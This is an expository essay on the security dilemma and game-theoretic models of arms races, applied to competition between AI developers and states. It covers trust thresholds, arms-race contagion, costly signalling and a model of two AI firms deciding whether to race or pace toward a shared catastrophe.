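# Security dilemmas in AI when the actors' interests are partly shared

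## What a security dilemma is, and why it needs partly shared interests

A security dilemma is a situation in which measures one actor takes for its own safety reduce the safety of others, who respond in kind. For example, a state builds warships to guard its trade. Its neighbours cannot know that the ships will only be used for that, so they build warships too. A few years later, all of them have paid for fleets and are in more danger than when they started, even if none of them wanted a war. Scholars of international relations have used the concept since the 1950s to explain how states with no hostile intentions toward one another drift into arms races and sometimes into fighting. It has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). The companies and governments that build AI fear falling behind each other, but they also have a common reason to fear an AI disaster that would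 harm everyone.

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma." Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, began with groups that live side by side with no authority above them, which scholars of international relations call anarchy. Each group worries about attack, so it gathers power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, there is no natural point at which they stop gathering power. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached nearly the same idea around the same time, but he blamed fear and human sinfulness more than the lack of a world government. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article about Herz, recounts that Butterfield argued in a 1951 book that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion.

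Later writers mostly build on Robert Jervis, whose *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows or move to a better neighbourhood without threatening anyone but burglars. States have few measures that harmless. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When the British politician Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese between the wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, he may well have meant it, but Japan still had to take the British navy into account.

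Unlike Butterfield, Jervis thought that the dilemma could be mild or severe, and that the difference could be explained. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) credits Jervis with explaining how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

### No shared interest, no dilemma

Compatible goals are a precondition here. Take two players in a strictly zero-sum game, one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose they divide ten points, and compare any outcome with an even split. For an outcome to be worse for both, each would have to get fewer than five, and then the total would be less than ten, which the rules exclude. Gambles change nothing as long as the players agree on the odds, because the average payoffs also add up to ten. One player can do terribly, but always to the other's profit. The two can never look back together on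 an outcome that both would have paid to avoid. (With three players, two can lose to the third, so the argument holds only for pairs.)

Both sides can therefore lose only in a game where their total payoff can shrink. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. It is inconsistent to call a rivalry zero-sum and also warn that both sides will regret it.

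The shared interest can be very small. Two states that want the same province have opposed interests in the province, but both would rather not pay for the armies. Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The officer concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that both sides could choose not to build, which would have kept the balance as it was without either spending anything.

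The dilemma also fades when actors' interests are fully shared. Jervis noted that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each welcomed the other's weapons because each counted on the other as an ally. The dilemma arises between the two extremes, among actors who would all lose from a breakdown but still have reason to fear one another.

### Race or restrain

Three small games cover most of that middle ground. In each, two players choose between racing (pressing ahead with a risky capability) and restraint (holding back for safety). The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a player overall, with player A's payoff first in every cell.

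In the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, each player prefers restraint if the other restrains and racing if the other races.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The older name, the stag hunt, comes from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who all stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the rest get nothing. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria, one in which both players restrain themselves, like hunters staying at their posts, and one in which both race, like hunters chasing rabbits. Both players prefer the first. Jervis listed the reasons a hunter might still leave his post. He might fear that another hunter doesn't understand the plan, will act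 on impulse when he sees a rabbit, or has doubts about a third hunter. Voicing these fears makes the problem worse because it gives the others grounds to doubt the speaker.

Let p be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint yields 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. Racing yields 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least p + 2, that is, when p is at least 2/3. This minimum probability is the trust threshold. A player who thinks the other side is only slightly more likely than not to restrain should race, even though both players like mutual restraint best and both know it.

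Suppose a new AI system raises the payoff for being the only one who races from 3 to 3.5. Racing now yields 1.5p + 2, and the threshold rises to 0.8. Two players who each put the chance of the other's restraint at 75 per cent would have held back before but will now race, even though they trust each other as much as they did and have no new ambitions.

If the payoff of racing alone rises again, to 4.5, restraint would need a p of 4/3, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The game then becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing is best for each player whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

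| Prisoner's Dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only remaining equilibrium gives each player 2. Complete confidence in the other side no longer helps, because a player who is certain the other will hold back has the strongest reason to race. The claim that "AI alters incentives" can mean either of these changes, and they call for different responses. Reassurance can work when the threshold is 0.8, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

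These results hold for a game played once. Jervis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated with no known end behaves much like a stag hunt. He also saw value in splitting one large transaction into many small ones, so that a betrayal does little harm and is noticed early. This remedy requires later rounds, which might not exist in a race towards a capability that settles the contest for good.

The first-mover advantage, meaning what an actor gains by racing while the other holds back, is only one of the payoffs that matter. Compared with racing, a player who restrains gains a = 4 − 3 = 1 if the other restrains and loses b = 2 − 0 = 2 if the other races. As long as a and b are both positive, the threshold is b/(a + b). Jervis emphasized b, arguing that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else and that states able to survive a nasty surprise can wait and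 see. This was the central disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe.

In the example, raising the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Lowering that payoff to −4 raises the threshold to 6/7, even though temptation has not increased. So AI could start a race just by making it more frightening to come second.

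Making mutual racing disastrous for both actors sometimes removes the dilemma. In the original trust dilemma, where racing alone has a payoff of 3, cutting the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to −1 makes restraint better whatever the other actor does. But if racing alone has a payoff of 4.5, the same cut produces Chicken, a game in which mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, so each wants the other to give way.

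| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Here trust discourages restraint, because a player who is confident that the other will hold back does better by racing. With these numbers, restraint is worth choosing only if the other side's chance of restraining is 2/3 or less. In each of the two equilibria where both players make a definite choice, one races and the other restrains. Jervis described the resulting tactics of committing oneself visibly, cutting communications and pretending not to understand the danger. He added that shared benefits can be used as a weapon in the same way as shared dangers, and gave the example of de Gaulle, who got what he wanted from the Common Market by threatening to break it up. A common interest in avoiding disaster therefore does not guarantee caution, and it gives leverage to whichever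 side seems readier to risk the disaster.

Two players stuck at 2 points each would both do better with an agreement that gave them 4 each, yet they may fail to reach one. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) examines the same puzzle in war. Because fighting is costly and risky, under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to it. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might miss them. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, where they cannot make a promise binding when breaking it would later be advantageous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, breaking a promise of restraint gains half a point. In the trust dilemma it loses a whole point, so a promise is nearly self-enforcing as long as the payoffs don't change. If both sides expect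 the 3 to become a 4.5 next year, a promise made this year is worth little. Jervis added that leaders cannot bind their successors. Fearon tied all this back to anarchy, since states with an authority above them could commit to using their weapons only for defence. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and puts more weight on commitment.

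### Where the payoffs come from

The tables take the numbers as given. Jervis also asked what sets them, and for military rivalry his answer came down to two variables.

One is the offence–defence balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack compared with defending. It affects arms races by setting how much each side must spend to answer the other. If half a dollar of defence cancels a dollar of attacking force, one side spends 100 million, the other restores its safety with 50 million, the first answers with 25 million, and the exchange dies out. If cancelling a dollar takes two dollars, the replies grow to 200, 400 and then 800 million. The balance also affects crises, because it helps determine whether it is better to strike first or to wait with the forces already in place. When striking first is better, even a state that wants peace has to consider it, and it knows that its opponent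 is considering it too.

The other variable is whether a state's defensive measures can be distinguished from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming others, peaceful states can recognise each other, and a state that starts to prepare an attack gives warning by buying offensive weapons. States can also agree to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Fortresses are the standard example of a defensive weapon because they cannot be moved to invade another state.

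Many people have doubted that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said at the disarmament talks between the wars that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Some examples support him. Anti-aircraft missiles can only be used when enemy aircraft come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them covering the battlefield. Forts are also defensive, but Hitler built them too. Jervis sided with the British foreign secretary John Simon, who replied that many cases are clear even if no exact line can be drawn. That seems right, but it leaves the theory weakest for general-purpose technologies, where most cases are close to the line.

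Combined, the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but a milder one: all may be able to feel safe at once |
| They can be told apart | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

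Jervis thought that most of history belongs in the top right box, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies that can defend can usually also advance. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. In the bottom left, states have security problems without a security dilemma in the strict sense, and if the offence is strong enough, even a contented state may attack to avoid being attacked first. Jervis suggested that Europe before 1914 would have belonged in the bottom right if its leaders had understood their own technology. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, but generals who had learned from Bismarck's quick victories believed the reverse and attacked when they should have manned their own trenches. (This is a little hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that nobody could have told offensive from defensive weapons in Europe for most of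 that period.) A state's box may depend more on beliefs about weapons than on the weapons themselves. Nobody has observed AI's military effects in a major war, so planners have only such beliefs to rely on.

Nuclear weapons change what counts as offensive or defensive. Neither side can shield its cities, so each stays safe by being able to destroy the other in return. Jervis treated this as equivalent to a world where defence has the advantage. By the same logic, a system that protects cities is offensive, because it lets its owner strike without being destroyed in return.

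Most of this theory assumes that states are unsure of each other's motives. This doubt causes much of the harm, but a security dilemma may not strictly require it. In Fearon's later model of arming, the loop starts because arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the state that arms. That state is then harder to deter, so its rival needs more arms, which make peace less valuable to the rival too.

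### Harm without malice or malfunction

AI policy adopted this way of thinking rather late. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that people working on AI risk sorted it into two categories: misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, taken by a malicious user or a careless engineer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation in turn shapes the technology.

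Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as an illustration. Interlocking timetables meant that armies had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on a prominent reading of the evidence this helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains could have made the war more likely even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

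Their questions are about whether AI changes the numbers in the tables. Does it blur the difference between defensive and offensive actions? Does it make a competition look winner-take-all? Does it force a choice between a system's safety and its performance? The first question applies Jervis's second variable to AI. The other two concern the rewards and risks of racing.

Developers' circumstances can also make a machine less safe. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing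 the unit. The case shows competitive pressure reducing safety, which is only part of a security dilemma, since nothing in it suggests that rival firms responded by disabling their own brakes.

Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Taken at face value, his remark describes the preferences of a player in a trust dilemma, who prefers to show restraint if the other side does and to race if the other side races. But a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have every reason to say the same thing.

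On the misuse and accident views, a better-behaved user or a more careful engineer would remove much of the danger. The structural view assumes that in many situations, replacing people would leave the risk about the same. In the trust dilemma with a threshold of 0.8, for example, a more cautious leader who puts the chance of the other side's restraint at 75 per cent would still do better by racing. But the structural view can be overstated, because leaders' judgements affect both the payoffs and p, and those judgements differ. Britain and France faced the same Germany after 1918, but France armed against it much more heavily because its leaders saw a greater threat and were willing to pay more for safety.

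Still, when the structure of the situation drives the actors' behaviour, one side can do little by acting alone, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to norms and institutions that change everyone's behaviour together. They said the parties would need to agree on what the problem is and where to set limits, and would need the technical means to monitor those limits and the political means to punish violations. Domestic regulators can supply much of this, but no legitimate authority exists to do it between states, which is the condition Herz started from in 1950.

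## How small doubts about motives can defeat a shared interest

The trust dilemma has a good equilibrium in which both players restrain themselves, and two rational players who know they are in that game ought to reach it. Jervis therefore put part of the blame for arms races on leaders who don't understand the spiral they are in. But leaders never see the other side's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that even when each player is nearly certain that the other would prefer mutual restraint, the remaining doubt can make both sides arm with probability one, even if neither makes a mistake.

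The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and is known as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In Schelling's example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and each further layer of suspicion adds a reason to shoot first. In Schelling's formal version, the fear starts with false alarms, because each side knows that the other might attack by mistake, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's version it starts with doubt about what the other side wants.

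### Who arms, and why the next player follows

Two countries decide at the same moment whether to buy a new weapon. Buying it is racing, and doing without it is restraint. One country's payoffs are:

| | The other holds back | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −d |
| Arm | μ − c | −c |

Here d is the loss from being the only one without the weapon, and μ is the gain from being the only one with it. The cost of arming, c, covers money and anything else that makes a leader reluctant. Prestige or a constituency that wants the weapon lowers c. Each side knows its own c, but knows only which values the other's might take and how likely they are. Baliga and Sjöström call each possible cost a "type."

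A type whose cost of arming, c, is below μ arms whatever the other side does. Even this type would prefer that neither side arms than that both do, because its payoff is 0 if neither arms and −c if both do.

Let q be the probability that the other side arms. Arming yields (1 − q)μ − c on average, and holding back yields −qd. A player therefore arms when c is no more than (1 − q)μ + qd. If d is larger than μ, this cut-off rises with q, so the more a player expects the other side to arm, the higher the cost it will accept to arm.

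Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and μ is 0.05. The 5 per cent of types with costs below 0.05 always arm. Everyone can work this out, so everyone puts q at 5 per cent or more, which raises the cut-off. Types with costs just above 0.05 then arm too. Everyone can work that out as well, so q rises again. The table shows these steps for two values of d.

| Round of reasoning | Share that arms if d = 0.8 | Share that arms if d = 1.2 |
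|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 13.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 15.3% | 33.7% |
| 8 | 18.0% | 68.6% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 100% |
| Limit | 20% | 100% |

With a loss of 0.8, each round adds three quarters of what the round before added, and the share of players who arm approaches 20 per cent. This figure can be checked using a player whose cost is exactly 0.2. If 20 per cent of opponents arm, arming yields 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.16 and holding back yields −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16, so this player is indifferent and everyone with a higher cost holds back. With a loss of 1.2, each round adds 1.15 times as much as the one before, and everyone arms by round ten.

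Baliga and Sjöström's general condition for this outcome, which they call the multiplier condition, is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of types with costs up to c. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F(c) equals c, so everyone arms once d reaches 1. Just below that point, a small increase in d greatly increases the share of types that arm, from a third when d is 0.9 to half when it is 0.95. Baliga and Sjöström's theorem assumes that d is larger than every possible cost. The 0.8 example falls outside it, because players with costs above 0.8 would hold back even if they were sure the other side would arm, but the indifference calculation still works.

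A small initial doubt has a large effect. In the 1.2 example there is a 90 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.95) that neither player is the kind that always arms. So nine times out of ten, both players arm although each would have held back if it had been sure of the other. Even a player whose cost is 0.9 arms, although its trust threshold is only about 26 per cent. If the gain from arming alone is cut to 0.001, so that one type in a thousand always arms, both players still arm, but the reasoning takes 30 rounds instead of ten. No cabinet is likely to reason through 30 rounds, so the prediction is more convincing where a few are enough.

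### When the chain breaks

Contagion continues only if, at each step, there are enough types who are just slightly more reluctant to arm than those before them. If too few types have a low reluctance to arm, the chain stops early. For example, if the loss stays at 1.2 and the gain at 0.05, but F(c) is c², most players are quite reluctant to arm, and there is an equilibrium in which only about 0.3 per cent of types do. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

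Being open about one side's motives can also be enough, even if the other side's stay hidden. Baliga and Sjöström note that no contagion can occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge. In the 1.2 example, suppose player B's cost is common knowledge and is above 0.1075. B can then hold back even though 5 per cent of opponents will arm against it. A knows this, so A can hold back too unless it is one of that 5 per cent.

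Most governments can't publish their preferences credibly, but they can talk. Economists call statements that are free to make and bind nobody "cheap talk," and here it looks useless. Every type of government, including those that plan to arm, wants the other side to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious code, in which players with low costs of arming announce themselves as hawks and the rest as doves, always ends in an arms race.

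They then found a stranger messaging scheme that works. The types most eager to arm, whom they call "very tough," say they are doves, because they want to arm against an unarmed opponent. The "normal" types, who are the most reluctant, also say they are doves. The "fairly tough" types in between say they are hawks. These types care most about doing the same as the other side, and calling themselves hawks lets them know what the other side will do. If both sides say they are hawks, both hold back, since each has revealed that it is not very tough. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say they are doves, both hold back unless one is lying and is really very tough.

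Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the 1.2 example gives 21 per cent very tough types, 15 per cent fairly tough and 64 per cent normal. The chance that both sides hold back rises from zero to about 43 per cent, but there is now a 27 per cent chance that a very tough player arms alone against a normal one who believed it. If the gain from arming alone is 0.001, the chance of mutual restraint is about 85 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the gain approaches zero.

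Baliga and Sjöström find loose historical parallels for all three strategies. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a naval holiday for 1913. Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but did not intend to keep to it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later made arms control agreements with it.

This result shows only that talk can help, and it is fragile because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore whatever the other says. Talk would not help in Schelling's version of the problem, because it cannot repair a faulty warning system. It also fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where trust does not help.

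### Schweller's objection

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias: What Security Dilemma?* (1996), the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that the whole literature was wrong about the cause of conflict. If all states wanted only security, and knew this about one another, none would have anything to fear or any need to arm. States that know they face an aggressor are in danger, but they have no dilemma, because arming is plainly the right response. On this view, conflict comes from states that want more than they have, and explaining it by mutual fear excuses them.

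Baliga and Sjöström's model supports part of this. If μ were zero, no type would always arm, and there would be an equilibrium in which everybody holds back. The contagion can start only if greed is possible, but neither player has to actually be greedy. In the 1.2 example, both players arm in the 90 per cent of cases where neither is greedy, so those arms races can't be explained by either state's greed.

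Charles Glaser accepted that states certain of each other's good intentions would be safe, but replied that they seldom have that certainty. Whether a state is greedy or insecure matters because the two call for opposite policies. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard prescription against a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and communicating resolve. The same measures can feed the fear that drives an insecure state. Glaser had argued since the 1990s that restraint, even unilateral restraint, could be the best choice for a state in an insecure world. One of his examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defences to avoid an arms race over each other's ability to retaliate.

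Sebastian Rosato rejects Schweller's view. He argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it nearly always makes them compete. If he is right, Glaser's insecure state is unlikely to find another state that will match its restraint.

### Paying to be believed

Andrew Kydd argued that a state can reveal its motives by making a sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. Political scientists call this a costly signal. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. He applied the result to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

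*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the model with simple numbers. Each player is either trustworthy, with the preferences of the trust dilemma, or untrustworthy, with those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither player knows which kind the other is.

| Outcome for the player | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| Races alone | 1 | 2 |
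| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| Restrains alone | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the players meet only once, and the chance that the other side is trustworthy is one in three. Even if every trustworthy opponent restrains, a trustworthy player who restrains gets 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages zero, while racing averages 1/3. So trustworthy players race, and two of them who meet will harm each other needlessly.

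Suppose the players meet twice, with equal stakes in both rounds, and that in the first round trustworthy players restrain and untrustworthy ones race. A trustworthy player who restrains expects zero in the first round but has a one-in-three chance of identifying a trustworthy partner and earning 2 in the second, for an expected total of 2/3. If it races, it expects 1/3 in the first round and nothing in the second, because others then take it for untrustworthy. An untrustworthy player who races expects 2/3 in the first round and nothing in the second. If it pretends to be trustworthy by restraining, it expects to lose 1/3 in the first round and gain 2/3 by cheating in the second, for a total of 1/3. Neither kind of player gains by imitating the other, so restraint in the first round shows that a player is trustworthy.

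Restraint in the first round shows that a player is trustworthy only if that round's stakes are neither too small nor too large relative to the second's. If they are 0.4 times as large, an untrustworthy player does better by pretending to be trustworthy (0.53 against 0.27), so restraint doesn't identify trustworthy players. If they are three times as large, a trustworthy player won't risk restraint, which yields 0.67 against 1 for racing. With trust at one in three, restraint distinguishes the two kinds of player when the first-round stakes are between 2/3 and 2 times those of the second.

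Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find such a range, however deep their initial mistrust. This holds with these payoffs, but the range gets very narrow as mistrust deepens. If the chance that the other side is trustworthy is one in ten, the first-round stakes must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the later ones. If it is one in a hundred, they must be between 0.02 and 0.0204 times the later ones. A government would have to know its rival's payoffs and suspicions extremely well to choose stakes within that range.

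Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. This was an easy test because the players knew the odds and their own payoffs exactly. The mechanism did appear, as trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative signals came from trustworthy players when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, compared with nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much.

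Cooperation was still much rarer than the theory predicts. When trust started at one in three, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that reassurance eases the security dilemma without removing it, and that initial mistrust matters more than Kydd allowed. The players were students playing for a dollar, so the results may not apply to foreign ministers, though it isn't obvious that foreign ministers would be more trusting.

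Kydd's argument also partly supports Schweller. If two trustworthy states can recognize each other, a rivalry that outlasts years of serious attempts at reassurance probably includes at least one state that wants more. The experiment weakens that inference, since so many trustworthy pairs failed.

### Telling fear from greed

An arms race is poor evidence about motives, and the more dangerous it is not to arm, the less a player can learn from seeing the other side arm. In the example where the loss is 1.2, every type arms, so a player who sees the other side arm should still put the chance of facing a type that always arms at 5 per cent. Where the loss is 0.8, only a fifth of types arm, and the same observation raises that chance to 25 per cent.

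Statements don't reliably reveal motives either. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most and least aggressive types both call themselves doves, while those who call themselves hawks are willing to hold back.

A frightened state should respond to toughness by arming and an opportunist by backing off, but a rival's reaction also depends on the technology of conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that toughness provokes toughness when the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large, and that otherwise it tends to make the other side give way. A rival may therefore back down because conflict would be too damaging, even if it is not an opportunist.

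Better evidence comes from choices that a greedy state would be less willing to make than a frightened one. Yoder and Haynes collect examples from the literature: passing up an easy chance to expand, cutting military investment, buying mainly defensive weapons, and joining institutions that constrain the state's behaviour. The stakes have to be high enough that a greedy state would not make the same choice to disguise its aims. How a state responds when the threat to it recedes is also informative. If it was arming out of fear, it should slow down, whereas a state with larger aims has no reason to. Germany kept arming after Britain accommodated it in 1935, which counts heavily against fear as the explanation. Private records can settle a case, though they usually become available too late. Joseph Goebbels admitted in 1940 that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies.

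Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, denies that any of this evidence is reliable, whether it concerns a state's domestic character or its behaviour. If he means that no evidence brings certainty, the experiment supports him, since even at the highest stakes about 15 per cent of the cooperative signals came from untrustworthy players. But about half of all the players were untrustworthy, so a cooperative signal at those stakes reduced the chance that a player was untrustworthy from about 50 per cent to about 15. Whether a state should act on such a signal depends on how much it would lose by being wrong.

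## Two AI firms facing one shared disaster, in a formal model

Rivals with a shared interest can fail to act on it even when neither doubts the other's motives. Prompted by AI companies' talk in September 2026 of slowing down together, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two such rivals in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The two firms care only about profit, know each other's payoffs and can watch each other's progress, and a single disaster would ruin both. At some levels of risk, the firms can both hold back without a government forcing them to, but at the same levels they can also end up racing, although both would prefer that neither did.

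### Capability, safety and profit

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has built and can start again at any time. A safety threshold represents how much capability the world can handle, given current safety research and the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. Pacing means developing at speed g.

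A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far that firm is above the threshold, so the less capable firm adds nothing to it. Because the risk comes from capability that already exists, a firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until the threshold rises to its level.

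Fudenberg and Koh express the risk as a hazard, a rate per unit of time. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of avoiding a disaster for one unit of time is about 41 per cent.

A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Profit rises at rate α with the firm's own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing.

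In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α is 2, β is 1, the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and g is 1/2. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace forever, profits grow at 0.5 and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its starting profit. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard works like extra discounting. With a hazard of 0.9, each firm is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345 times its starting profit.

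In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises with the leader's distance above the threshold. They summarise a rising hazard by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The calculations below use a constant hazard of 0.9, which is simpler and gives the same values as their example.

### Two cutoffs

The main theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. Two cutoffs divide the possible levels of risk.

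| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

Slowing from full speed to the threshold's speed costs a firm 1.0 of profit growth from its own capability. If its rival slows too, the firm avoids 0.5 of damage from the rival's progress, so the net cost is 0.5. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile once the hazard it avoids exceeds 0.5. A leader that slows alone bears the full cost of 1.0, so slowing is worthwhile for it only if the hazard avoided exceeds 1.0. The gap between the cutoffs equals the damage from the rival's extra progress. If neither firm's progress hurt the other, the cutoffs would coincide, and the firms could not get stuck in a race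 that both disliked at any level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a leader that starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, while its rival has 0.10. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader. If it instead slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. Slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if both firms then keep to that speed, but only 0.340 if the rival races on and the leader has to start racing again. The leader should therefore slow down only if the rival will do the same once it catches up.

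These figures imply a low trust threshold of about 17 per cent. The threshold rises quickly with the size of the lead, to about 48 per cent at a lead of 0.2, and at 0.3 no amount of trust is enough. This goes against the common idea that a firm far ahead is best placed to slow down. But the result depends on the kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh study, in which the leader lets its rival draw level. A leader that could slow down and keep its lead would give up less.

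Delay also affects whether the firms pause. If they are level and less than about 0.06 above the threshold, they do better to pause and wait. Further above it, they keep racing because waiting would give up too much growth while the danger continues. Two racing firms would pass that 0.06 mark about an eighth of a time unit after crossing the threshold.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A higher hazard also favours pacing, and so does patience when the hazard rises with distance. But even safety research almost as fast as racing does not always remove the racing equilibrium.

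The threat that both firms will race forever if either stops pacing can keep them both pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers pacing to a race. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium.

A firm can also gain something by pausing on its own, because its rival is then alone in the lead and the rival's desire to keep its own profits protects both firms. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to put an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound holds only if safety advances at more than half of racing speed and firms discount the future at a rate above α.

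### Harm to the firms and harm to everyone else

With a hazard of 0.3, each firm's payoff is 0.435 if both race and 0.4 if both pace. Because both firms prefer the outcome where both race, their race is not a coordination failure, and there is no security dilemma between them.

The risk is low only relative to the firms' profits. At a hazard of 0.3, there is a 26 per cent chance of disaster within one time unit, and a race that never stops will certainly end in disaster. The firms accept this risk because they discount distant profits. People outside the firms may lose far more than profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own losses, and note that pacing would be easier if firms counted any of society's losses.

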